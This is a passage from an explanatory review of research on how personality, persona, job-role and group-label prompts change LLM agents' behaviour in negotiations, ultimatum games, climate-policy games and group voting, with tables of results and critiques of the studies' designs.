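Dominance had no clear effect on whether agents reached a deal. Every 50 points of dominance raised the gain from each completed deal over the chair by about $4, and dominance also helped slightly in the job contract. So agents lost deals because they lacked warmth, and assertiveness by itself did little harm.

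MIT Sloan describes two entries that fit this pattern. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned from listening to get as much as it could out of the deal. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value.

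These results are correlations, since the entrants chose their own prompts. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall winner, for instance, had its agent analyse its goals and set a walkaway point before each negotiation, which has little to do with character. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. A warm prompt did not guarantee a good deal in any single negotiation, though a small advantage can add up over hundreds of them.

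Vaccaro and Curhan, who were among the organisers, propose a stronger design in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026). Researchers would assign levels of warmth and dominance to agents directly, in every combination, and pair the agents with one another systematically. They warn that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models.

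The advantage of warmth probably also depends on how easily the counterpart can leave. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Curhan as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway. This could explain why the competition's results differed from those of Jeon and colleagues. At most about 6% of the negotiations in their study failed, so a competitive agent could concentrate on the price with little risk of losing a deal. In the MIT exercises, between 25% and 37% failed, so keeping the other side talking was much more valuable.

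Tough instructions do not always change the outcome in either direction, and in a marketplace that Anthropic ran, aggressive instructions had no significant effect.

### The same persona in English and Korean

A company that sells in several countries might translate its agent's persona into each local language. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) tests whether a translated persona works the same way, using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as both buyer and seller.

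The study used 12 items for sale, such as phones, cars and housing, from a research collection of haggling scenarios, and gave each side a private target price. Cooperative buyers were told to concede readily to get a quick deal, and headstrong buyers were told to hold firmly to their target and concede slowly. Neutral buyers, the baseline, had no persona text. In half of the negotiations, the seller's prompt also included an urgent need for cash. Each combination was run three times in each of two languages, for a total of 432 negotiations, of which 430 gave usable results.

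The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. All of the difference came from neutral and headstrong buyers:

| Buyer's persona | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The headstrong persona raised agreement by 9 points in English and lowered it by 14 points in Korean, relative to the neutral baseline. A developer who tested it only in English would have concluded that stubbornness helps close deals.

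This odd result is largely due to the low English baseline. When the seller had no urgent need for cash, English neutral buyers reached a deal only 11% of the time. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer walked away, typically within eight turns, because it treated its target as a hard limit. The headstrong instructions may have accidentally prevented some failures of this kind. Unlike the neutral instructions, they hinted that the buyer could go above its target and that losing the deal was bad, by allowing a concession when needed "to avoid losing the deal entirely".

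Opening offers were similar in the two languages, but afterwards Korean sellers gave up an additional 0.35 of the distance between the two targets, and Korean buyers gave up 0.09 less than English ones. Korean sellers also softened their refusals and counteroffers in 11.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% in English. These politeness figures come from another language model's labels, and Eom and Khandwekar do not treat them as proof of a cause.

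The design also does not show which part of the translation mattered. Eom and Khandwekar translated the persona along with the conversation, so the Korean wording of "headstrong" may be stronger or weaker than the English. Both agents always used the same language, so the effect could come from the buyer, the seller or both. Testing an English-speaking buyer with Korean instructions, or a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, would help separate these explanations.

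The evidence from a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, was weaker. When it was used as both buyer and seller, the agreement rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0 to 28.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The increase was similar for all three personas, between 12 and 15 points, and headstrong buyers closed more deals than neutral ones in both languages. The reversal found with Gemini may therefore be specific to that model.

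### What the agreed prices leave out

Korean buyers also seemed to get better prices. The average normalised price, where lower is better for the buyer, was 0.51 in English deals and 0.26 in Korean ones. But Eom and Khandwekar caution that the two averages cover different sets of negotiations, because many of the English ones ended without a price. Statisticians call this **selection**, because the outcome decides which cases enter the average.

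Nearly all cooperative buyers reached a deal in both languages, so selection cannot explain much of the difference in their prices. Their average price was still lower in Korean, at 0.70 compared with 0.94 when the seller was not in a hurry, and 0.43 compared with 0.75 when it was. Korean therefore seems to have favoured the buyer in these negotiations.

Selection is a much bigger problem for comparisons between personas. One remedy is to calculate the buyer's expected share, which counts a failed negotiation as zero:

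expected share = deal rate × (1 − z)

Eom and Khandwekar report the deal rate and average price for every condition, which is enough to calculate it for cooperative and neutral buyers:

| Language and seller | Buyer | Deal rate | Average z in deals | Buyer's share in deals | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not urgent | Cooperative | 100% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| English, not urgent | Neutral | 11% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
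| English, urgent | Cooperative | 97% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English, urgent | Neutral | 39% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Korean, not urgent | Cooperative | 97% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Korean, not urgent | Neutral | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Korean, urgent | Cooperative | 100% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Korean, urgent | Neutral | 97% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

In the first pair of rows, the neutral buyer's share is 0.08 and the cooperative buyer's is 0.06 when failed negotiations are counted. Even this small lead is uncertain, because the neutral buyer's average price comes from only four deals. The agreed prices alone exaggerate the lead, giving shares of 0.73 and 0.06.

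The neutral buyer keeps a small lead in the next two pairs. It has a large advantage on both measures only with an urgent Korean seller, because there it closed almost every deal and still paid close to its target. A seller in a hurry will tolerate a buyer who won't make concessions, much as Curhan suggested for counterparts with poor alternatives.

The formula assumes that a buyer who fails to reach a deal gains nothing and loses nothing, but in practice the buyer may be able to go to another seller. If an English neutral buyer could do that and keep 0.3 of the distance between the targets, its expected share would rise from 0.08 to 0.35, and walking away would seem sensible. But if the buyer lost more than about 2% of that distance with each failure, for example through wasted time, the cooperative persona would do better.

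The seller's expected gain is the deal rate × z. A seller who was not in a hurry could expect 0.94 from an English cooperative buyer and 0.03 from a neutral one. Removing the cooperative persona raised the buyer's expected gain by 0.02 and lowered the seller's by 0.91. Nearly all of the seller's loss was value that neither side received.

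## Personality profiles and how they compare with people

Experimenters chose labels such as "headstrong" and "cunning" for their own studies, so there are no human data on how headstrong people bargain. But psychologists have measured a few standard personality traits in many thousands of people. A researcher can prompt a model with one of these traits and compare how the model changes with how people who have more or less of the trait differ.

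### From a trait to a prompt

Most studies use the **Big Five** personality traits: openness (curiosity), conscientiousness (organisation and reliability), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (emotional volatility). A prompt has to specify the trait, whether it is high or low, and how strong it is. Prompts usually do this with adjectives.

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) use a common method to write personality prompts. They describe each trait with seven pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unkind–kind and cold–warm, and set its intensity with a nine-level scale of qualifiers. At level 2, the agreeableness prompt begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful" and continues with cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The level 8 prompt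 applies "very" to the opposite adjectives.

A full profile combines all five traits. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, gave each agent three adjectives per trait, adding "very" if the trait was strong, "a bit" if it was weak and no qualifier if it was in between.

Personality prompts change how models answer personality questionnaires. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a rank correlation of at least 0.80 between the prompted level of a trait and the model's questionnaire score in 11 of 12 models. A model whose score matches its prompt may still not bargain like a person with that score.

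The **dark factor of personality** is the tendency to put one's own benefit above other people's, even at their expense. Psychologists regard this trait as the common core of narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits. The five descriptions in the ultimatum game study by Ferraz and colleagues, from fair-minded to ruthless, were levels of it. Each prompt explained the trait, then gave the agent a level from 1 to 5 and a short description. Level 1 includes "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and level 5 includes "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests".

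### Agreeableness and the chance of a deal

Of the Big Five, agreeableness has the clearest effect on negotiations. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo agents play 1,500 games with ten personalities, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait. In the simpler game, two agents had six rounds to divide $100, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Disagreeable agents failed to reach a deal in many games but got some of the best terms when they did. In deals with highly agreeable opponents, they averaged $67 when they made the first offer and $59 when the opponent did.

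This advantage shrank when the agents had something to trade. In the second game, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. An apple was worth $1 to one agent and $3 to the other, a crepe was worth the reverse, and a banana was worth $2 to both. An equal split of everything gave each agent $30, but each got $40 if they both took all of their favourite item and half the bananas. Highly agreeable agents were among the best at finding such trades. Across all personalities, agents reached agreement 89% of the time in this game, compared with 64% in the simpler one.

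Some evidence suggests that people are similar. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a human study in which agreeableness and extraversion put people at a disadvantage when they haggled over a fixed sum, but not when both sides could gain by trading.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-S4*, report an even larger effect in simulated job negotiations. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal with an AI hiring manager 95% of the time, and disagreeable ones never did. Extraverts and introverts reached deals at the same rate, 60%.

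### Does raising agreeableness do anything?

Keluskar and colleagues tested agreeableness in teams of agents that coded, developed research ideas or haggled over products. They usually gave every agent in a team the same personality, including the buyer and the seller.

Low agreeableness greatly changed how the agents talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, when the agents had no persona, 44% of conversational moves were questions, disagreements or suggestions, and the rest acknowledged a teammate's contribution. Low agreeableness raised the 44% share to 93%, while high agreeableness left it almost unchanged at 42%.

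The hostility had little effect on coding. Grok-3 completed significantly fewer milestones, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 did not. Keluskar and colleagues think the formal requirements of a program keep the work on track however badly the agents treat each other. When the agents developed research ideas, which have no such requirements, GPT-4o's milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Grok-3 and DeepSeek also did worse, but Claude did not. High agreeableness had no significant effect on either kind of work.

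They attribute this asymmetry to developers having already trained models to be cooperative and seek consensus. Prompting for more agreeableness therefore adds little, while prompting for less goes against the training and has a large effect. They conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to make models adversarial. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by comparing a model before and after that training.

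It also fits their bargaining results poorly. The table shows the agreement rate in 100 negotiations per condition. The last column is for a milder description of a disagreeable agent.

| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Low, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

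High agreeableness raised the agreement rate by 34 points for GPT-4o and 29 for Claude, almost as much as low agreeableness reduced it. The paper describes GPT-4o's bargaining as the only case in which high agreeableness had a significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's 95% confidence intervals, which do not overlap (22–40% without a persona and 50–69% with high agreeableness). The paper also gives 40% as Claude's rate without a persona, which would make the increase smaller. DeepSeek's 8-point increase could be due to chance.

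The training explanation therefore seems to apply better to conversation than to deals. A model can be friendly by default and still reluctant to accept a price. GPT-4o failed to reach a deal in 63% of negotiations without a persona, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The disagreeable agents still negotiated. Those running on GPT-4o almost never accepted an offer, but they moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-4o agents without a persona. Keluskar and colleagues also told some agents to keep making proposals but never to accept an offer. With that instruction, GPT-4o agents changed their offers in only 63% of negotiations and Claude agents never did, whereas disagreeable Claude agents changed theirs in 36%.

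### Low agreeableness or plain hostility?

Words such as "cold" and "harsh" describe a disagreeable person, but they are also insults. A model given seven such words may be reacting to their negativity, so the experiment may measure sensitivity to hostile language as well as the effect of the trait. This problem is widespread. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), for example, defines low agreeableness with words including "harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile".

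Keluskar and colleagues tested this objection with more neutral wording, describing a disagreeable agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. This wording lowered GPT-4o's agreement rate by 21 points, compared with 36 points for the original adjectives. That is 58% of the original effect, compared with 61% in DeepSeek and 68% in Claude.

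In research tasks, neutral wording restored most of GPT-4o's performance, to 8.9 milestones. DeepSeek's rose only from 5.8 to 6.1, far below the 9.75 it reached without a persona. Hostile adjectives therefore seem to explain much of the persona's effect in some models and tasks and very little in others.

The two descriptions also differ in content. The original adjectives include "selfish" and "uncooperative", which are directly relevant to whether someone would accept a deal, while a candid, independent-minded negotiator could still be generous. The smaller effect may come from removing the insults, from describing a milder character, or both.

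Wang and colleagues instead tried to balance each description by giving every personality one strength and one drawback. They described the conscientious agent as one that "reliably finishes what it starts" but is slow to abandon a plan. The balanced wording still conveyed the traits. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge that was not told which personality had produced each text rated the agreeable agent's writing 7.0 out of 7 for agreeableness, compared with 5.3 for an agent with no marked trait.

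They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a partner for a task from six agents that supposedly differed only in personality. It never chose the agreeable one in 375 trials. When it had no persona of its own, it picked the conscientious agent 69% of the time and the open agent in every creative task. Personality descriptions can thus affect which partner a model chooses even when they contain no insulting adjectives.

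But this study does not settle the objection for bargaining, because none of its tasks was a negotiation. It also had no disagreeable agent, since all five marked personalities were at the high end of a trait. A balanced version of low agreeableness might describe someone who protects their own interests well but can be slow to compromise.

### Dark traits in models and people

Ferraz and colleagues collected about 400,000 ultimatum game decisions from their 17 open models, roughly 340,000 of them from agents with a dark-factor level. They compared these with data from an earlier German study, in which 4,166 people had filled in a dark-factor questionnaire and chosen between the same options with €40 to divide.

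As proposers, both people and models offered even splits less often at higher dark-factor levels, but the models changed more. The share of people who offered an even split fell from 90% at the lowest of five levels to 34% at the highest. The models' share fell from 91% to 17%, a drop about a third larger. Fair offers became less common at higher levels in all 17 models, though the correlation ranged from −0.04 to −0.87. The most sensitive models switched abruptly from always making fair offers to always making selfish ones.

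Some exaggeration is unsurprising, because the prompt told each model its trait level and asked it to respond accordingly, while nobody asks a person with a high questionnaire score to behave in line with the score.

Ferraz and colleagues also suggest that models are more selfish by default, because models made fair offers 49% of the time overall and people 81%. The comparison does not support this, because the experiment had equal numbers of agents at each level, while the human average is close to the 90% at the lowest level, which implies that most people were near the low end. A valid comparison would weight the levels the same way in both groups or use the models without a persona.

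As responders, the models did not follow the human pattern. From the lowest level to the highest, people's acceptance of the €8 offer fell by 76 points, while the models' rose by 6.5. The paper's introduction states the human finding backwards, but its results are clear. Overall acceptance rates were nearly identical, at 80% for models and 81% for people, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have concluded that the models were realistic.

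Responders with high scores are inclined both to take the money and to retaliate, and in people the inclination to retaliate seems to have been stronger. The rewritten prompts instead made ruthless responders more inclined to take the money.

Rewriting the descriptions made the five retested models less like people. In people, the correlation between the dark factor and acceptance is −0.31. Models given the original descriptions came close to that figure, but the rewritten descriptions made the correlation positive and widened the gap between human and model acceptance rates for all five models. The models followed the new descriptions more closely, but those descriptions were wrong about how people with such personalities behave.

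Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters more in ambiguous situations. A proposer must guess what the other player will accept, while a responder knows exactly what each option pays. This may explain why the dark factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the models' proposals but only 4% in their responses. It does not explain why people differed from the models, since people faced the same clear payoffs as responders and varied even more in that role than as proposers.

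### A dispute over a jersey

Kwon and colleagues compared people and models in a longer conversation. A buyer and a seller quarrel over a jersey that the buyer ordered online for a sick nephew. They negotiate over a refund, negative reviews and an apology, and each side's score depends on how much it cares about the issues it wins.

The researchers used 248 conversations between people with known Big Five scores. They simulated 500 more with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older models. They drew the agents' personality profiles from the human distribution, so extreme profiles cannot explain any exaggeration in the simulated conversations.

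The table shows the statistically significant predictors of a party's score. The trait figures are regression coefficients, which give the change in score for a one-unit rise in the trait.

| Predictor | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own agreeableness | −4.38 | −2.50 | −4.48 | None |
| Own other traits | Extraversion +1.67 | None | Conscientiousness +1.72, openness +1.94 | None |
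| Partner's traits | None | Agreeableness +3.05, extraversion −1.42 | None | None |
| Seller's score minus buyer's | +33.7 | −24.1 | −10.6 | −6.4 |

Agreeable agents scored lower in all three models, while no trait predicted people's scores. Whether an agent was the buyer or the seller also mattered far more in the models than among people. Sellers did much better than buyers with GPT-4o mini, but buyers did better with the other two models and slightly better among people.

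Neuroticism was the trait that predicted whether people accepted an offer. A one-unit rise in a person's neuroticism lowered the odds that they would accept by about 23% (coefficient −0.26) and raised the odds that their partner would accept by about 31% (+0.27). Neuroticism did not predict acceptance in any of the language models.

The contrast in scores may be somewhat overstated. There can be a small effect even when a result is not statistically significant, and questionnaires measure human traits imperfectly, which weakens correlations. The design may also have strengthened the link in the models. Because agreeable people in the human data cared more about the apology, Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents care more about it too. Agreeableness could therefore have affected the agents' scores through what they wanted as well as how they negotiated. Sample size is unlikely to explain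 the contrast for Claude and Gemini, which had about as many conversations as people did.

Exaggerated traits are a problem for anyone who uses simulated people to test a policy or train a mediator. A company that tested its complaints process on these agents might conclude that agreeable customers need protection from bad settlements, and it would probably miss the neurotic customers who are reluctant to settle at all.

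Researchers also can't fix this by scaling every effect down. That might work for proposers in the ultimatum game, but for responders the effect went in the wrong direction, and in the jersey dispute the models responded to a different trait from the one that mattered in people.

### Personas from measured behaviour

Better data about people may do more than better adjectives to make personas behave like real people. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, built personas from a survey that paid 1,000 Americans according to their choices and measured 21 aspects of their economic behaviour, such as altruism, patience, trust and willingness to punish. They gave each of 1,000 agents one person's survey results, age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test.

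The agents then divided 100 coins in an ultimatum game. Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more willing to accept as offers rise. The personas made the models reject unfair offers more often.

Kitadai and colleagues measured the remaining difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to shift to match another. Lower values mean a closer match to people.

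| Model | Responder, no persona | Responder, 21 traits | Proposer, no persona | Proposer, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.090 | 1.13 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.141 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227 | 0.172 | 1.49 | 1.15 |

For responders, the distance fell by 69% in GPT-4o, 58% in Claude and 24% in Gemini. A shorter persona of six traits reduced Gemini's distance by 64%. Kitadai and colleagues suspect that Gemini followed the longer list too literally and rejected too many offers.

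Proposers improved less, by 13% to 23% with all 21 traits. Gemini's offers were still unlike the spread of human offers. It almost always offered 40 coins without a persona and mostly offered 50 with one.

These results are more encouraging than the dark-factor ones, perhaps because the personas included each person's willingness to punish. The models had to infer this from Ferraz and colleagues' original descriptions. But including it also makes the test easier, since a responder's choice largely measures willingness to punish.

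The survey and the human game data came from different groups of people, so the study can only show that the agents resemble people as a group. The overall distribution could match even if individual agents behaved quite unlike the people their personas were based on. A stronger test would have the same people take the survey and play the game, then compare each person with the agent based on them.

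### The case for personality engineering

Vaccaro and Curhan are optimistic about agents as a research tool even though agents differ from people. They propose assigning warmth and dominance to agents directly, as the starting point for a wider method they call **personality engineering**.

Vaccaro and Curhan argue that people are poorly suited to this kind of experiment. Two people who are told to be "somewhat warm" will interpret the instruction differently, and either may turn cold when the other side is hostile. Few people can stay both very warm and very dominant, although many theories of negotiation recommend it. Vaccaro and Curhan expect AI agents to maintain both traits more reliably, and thousands of agents can negotiate in the time it takes to recruit a few human participants.

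This would make it practical to test, for example, an agent that starts warm and becomes dominant when it is time to close the deal. Researchers could also run the same negotiation with Big Five profiles and with warmth and dominance profiles to see whether the two systems predict the same outcomes.

The jersey dispute shows the main risk, which is that a large simulation could estimate the effect of agreeableness very precisely and still be wrong about people. Vaccaro and Curhan recognise that results from agents are not interchangeable with results from people. They propose using large simulations to explore the possibilities, then smaller experiments with people to find the differences and correct for them statistically.

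Whether correction is needed depends on the question. A firm deciding how warm its purchasing agent should be when bargaining with other AI agents can measure the deals directly. It doesn't need to know whether a person with the same profile would have made them.

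## Job roles and group labels that outweigh the stated incentives

Unlike a personality trait, a job usually determines what an agent wants from a particular deal. An environmental activist wants climate action, for example, and an industrialist wants profit. If the rules of a game reward something else, the agent's prompt gives it conflicting goals. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) created such conflicts on purpose in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* and concluded that agents follow the job over the incentives. Their results are striking, but the agents without a job also received different instructions, so the conclusion is less secure than the title suggests.

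### Four players and a climate policy

The game has four players, and each chooses between a green option and another one.

| Player | Green choice | Other choice | From its persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Clean production | Pollute | "You prefer profitability and flexibility" |
| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules as they are | "Regulation pleases citizens and activists but angers industry" |
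| Environmental activist | Campaign | Save resources | "silence risks losing momentum" |
| Citizens | Pay more for green products | Buy cheap | Green products yield "cleaner communities long-term" |

All four players choose without seeing the others' choices, and there are 16 possible outcomes. In the **green transition**, everyone makes the green choice. In the **tragedy of the commons**, no one does, which serves each player's own interest but harms the group.

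Manoranjan and Gaikwad used 53 scenarios, each with a story and a payoff for every player in every outcome. In 41 of them, such as one with a steep carbon tax, the green transition is a Nash equilibrium and the tragedy is not. In the other 12, such as one with a trade embargo on clean technology, the reverse is true.

The agents received either personas or neutral player numbers, and either the full payoff table or only the story. Each scenario ran five times in each of the four resulting conditions, with one model playing all four roles. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

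### When polluting pays

One of the 12 polluting scenarios is a debt crisis. The industrialist earns 15 points by polluting if nobody else goes green, and 9.5 if everyone else does. Clean production earns it between -0.5 and 3 points, so polluting is the better choice whatever the others do. The tragedy equilibrium also requires the government not to regulate, the activist to stay quiet and the citizens to buy cheap goods.

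The table shows how often the four agents reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

| Model | Polluting pays, personas | Polluting pays, no personas | Green pays, personas | Green pays, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Qwen-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

When the payoffs were visible, no group with personas reached the payoff-driven equilibrium. Without personas, both Qwen models usually reached it, while Llama and Mistral never did. When the payoffs were hidden, only Qwen-7B groups reached it, in 4 of 60 runs with personas and 4 of 60 without.

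Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green transitions. Practically all of these come from scenarios in which the payoffs favored going green. When the payoffs favored polluting, the green transition was not an equilibrium, so no run in those scenarios could count as one. The figure therefore doesn't show that personas steered agents to go green against their incentives.

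The payoffs also had more influence on agents with personas than the zeros suggest. When these agents saw only the story, all four went green in 45% of the polluting scenarios with Llama and 58% with Mistral. When they saw the payoffs, every group with either model ended up with a mixture of green and other choices.

A single role could produce that result. If the activist always campaigned and the other three always followed their payoffs, the group would still reach the tragedy equilibrium 0% of the time. In one run with visible payoffs, Qwen-7B's industrialist polluted despite its persona, citing the higher numbers in the table. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report outcomes for whole groups, so it is unclear which roles acted against their payoffs.

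The 65% and 90% figures are also somewhat uncertain. The appendix counts these runs as equilibria, but its tally of outcomes records none of them as the full tragedy. The statistical tests treat every equilibrium in a polluting scenario as a tragedy, though some of the runs may have reached a different equilibrium.

### When going green pays

In the green scenarios, removing the personas had the opposite effect, lowering Qwen-32B's equilibrium rate from 75% to 17% when the payoffs were visible. Showing the payoffs also lowered the rate for agents without personas, which had reached equilibrium 96% of the time when they had only the story.

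Without a persona, Qwen-32B reached the equilibrium in 90% of the scenarios where it was the less green outcome, but in only 17% of those where it was the greener one. An agent that followed its payoffs would reach the equilibrium in both, so this is some evidence against the idea that removing a persona uncovers such an agent. The model seems instead to have preferred the less green options. The neutral prompt called it "a player in a strategic game", which may have suggested that selfish choices were appropriate.

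Group results also magnify small changes in individual behaviour. If there is one equilibrium and each of the four agents independently makes the right choice 64% of the time, the group reaches it only 17% of the time (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17). The fall to 17% could therefore happen even if most agents still made the green choice.

Outcomes also varied when the personas were worded differently. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions, including a bare job title, a set of crude stereotypes and one that renamed the industrialist a "Business Leader". Across the seven, each model averaged between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, and some scenarios produced five. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute this variation to the wording rather than chance, but the test they cite compares the four models with each other. Repeating a single wording just as often would have shown how much the outcomes vary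 by chance.

### Is following a role an error?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the effect "role identity bias". They use Nash equilibrium to check whether agents respond to incentives, and they acknowledge that an equilibrium may not be desirable. Still, "bias" implies that the agents made a mistake, and an agent with an activist's motives is arguably right to act on them.

In game theory, a player's payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about. The activist's persona describes someone who wants ambitious climate action. If the payoff table awards more points for silence, the prompt gives two incompatible descriptions of the same player's preferences. An agent that campaigns has ranked the outcomes by the persona instead of the table, which is not a failure of reasoning.

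Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, make a more general argument that supports this reply. They hold that people's behaviour depends heavily on what is appropriate for their role and situation, and that a language model can simply be told to act as someone in a particular job would. They think such a model typically fails by forgetting its role. A model playing an activist that dropped its campaign because of a number in a table could be an example.

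This defence is weaker for the industrialist, whose persona favours profit. In the debt crisis, the persona and the payoffs both favour polluting. Yet in a similar economic crisis, Qwen-7B's industrialist, given only a persona and the story, chose clean production and cited sustainability and corporate responsibility. The persona mentions public scrutiny, but in the story the government had suspended enforcement. The model seems to have followed a general preference for responsible behaviour more than its assigned role.

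Whether following a role is an error also depends on what the payoffs represent. If they measure a principal's interests, an agent that ignores them costs the principal money. GPT-5's self-interested persona in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a clearer error, because the agent's stated goal was to collect points and the persona made it collect fewer. In a simulated policy debate, however, an activist who abandons the cause for a few points would be useless. But a policymaker might take the result of such a simulation as evidence of how activists respond to incentives, when it mostly reflects how the designer described the activists.

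The experiment can't settle the dispute because the neutral and persona prompts differed in two ways. The neutral prompt left out the persona, and it also told agents to "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided", which the persona prompt did not. The difference between 0% and 90% could come from either change or both.

According to Manoranjan and Gaikwad's appendix, agents who saw the payoffs were also instructed to identify a Nash equilibrium. If that included the agents with personas, it supports the paper's conclusion, because those agents had a reason to look for the equilibrium and still didn't play it. But the prompt template in the appendix doesn't contain this instruction, and identifying an equilibrium is different from choosing it.

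One of the seven wordings would provide a better test. It kept the personas but told agents that their main objective was to maximise their payoff and that the persona should affect only their style. An agent that still campaigned when doing so lowered its payoff would clearly be making a mistake. Manoranjan and Gaikwad do not report the results for this wording separately.

The findings may also not apply to current systems, because all four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The agents played only one round. The results on polluting come from 12 scenarios, each run five times with little randomness, which gives less information than 60 separate scenarios would.

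### Agents that vote by label

Unlike a job role, a group label need not imply any motives. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told agents only which model family they and their peers belonged to. A prompt might begin by calling the agent "a Gpt agent" and list another as a Qwen. The agents had no personas or private goals, and they won or lost as a group.

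The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In Leader Election, they had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they removed one agent at a time by a two-thirds vote until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two peers of its choice.

To find out whether the agents split into factions, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an **agreement graph**, a network of who voted with whom after being in contact. The strength of the link from agent A to agent B is:

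link = (times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent) / (times A messaged B)

If A messaged B in five rounds and B's next vote matched A's in three of them, the link is 0.6. Del Giudice and colleagues then divided the average link between agents with the same label by the average between agents with different labels, so averages of 0.6 and 0.3 give a ratio of 2. Pairs that never made contact count as zero, so the ratio reflects both whom agents talked to and whom they agreed with.

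They also used an algorithm to find clusters in a version of the graph that counts matching votes. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. They called a set of runs factional only if it passed statistical tests on both the ratio and the clusters.

All 24 experiments with model-family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table shows the cluster scores for nine agents from three families of equal size.

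| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Actual model | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True families | Actual model | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Label shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled families | Actual model | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colours | Label shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | Actual model | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The most informative control shuffled the labels. The clusters then matched the false labels rather than the actual models, so the agents had not formed them by recognising models like themselves from their writing. The agents were also poor at detecting the deception. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked models which family they belonged to, those with a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time.

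The colour results show that labels can divide agents even when the reputations of the model families play no part, since there is no reason to trust a teal agent more than a coral one. In Exclusion, the shuffled colours divided the agents even more sharply than the shuffled family names did.

### The cost of taking sides

Labelled groups succeeded less often and wrote more to reach a decision. Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the election with questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. In this version, the elected agent's answer became the group's answer.

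| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Extra tokens with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 14% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 10% |
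| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 9% |

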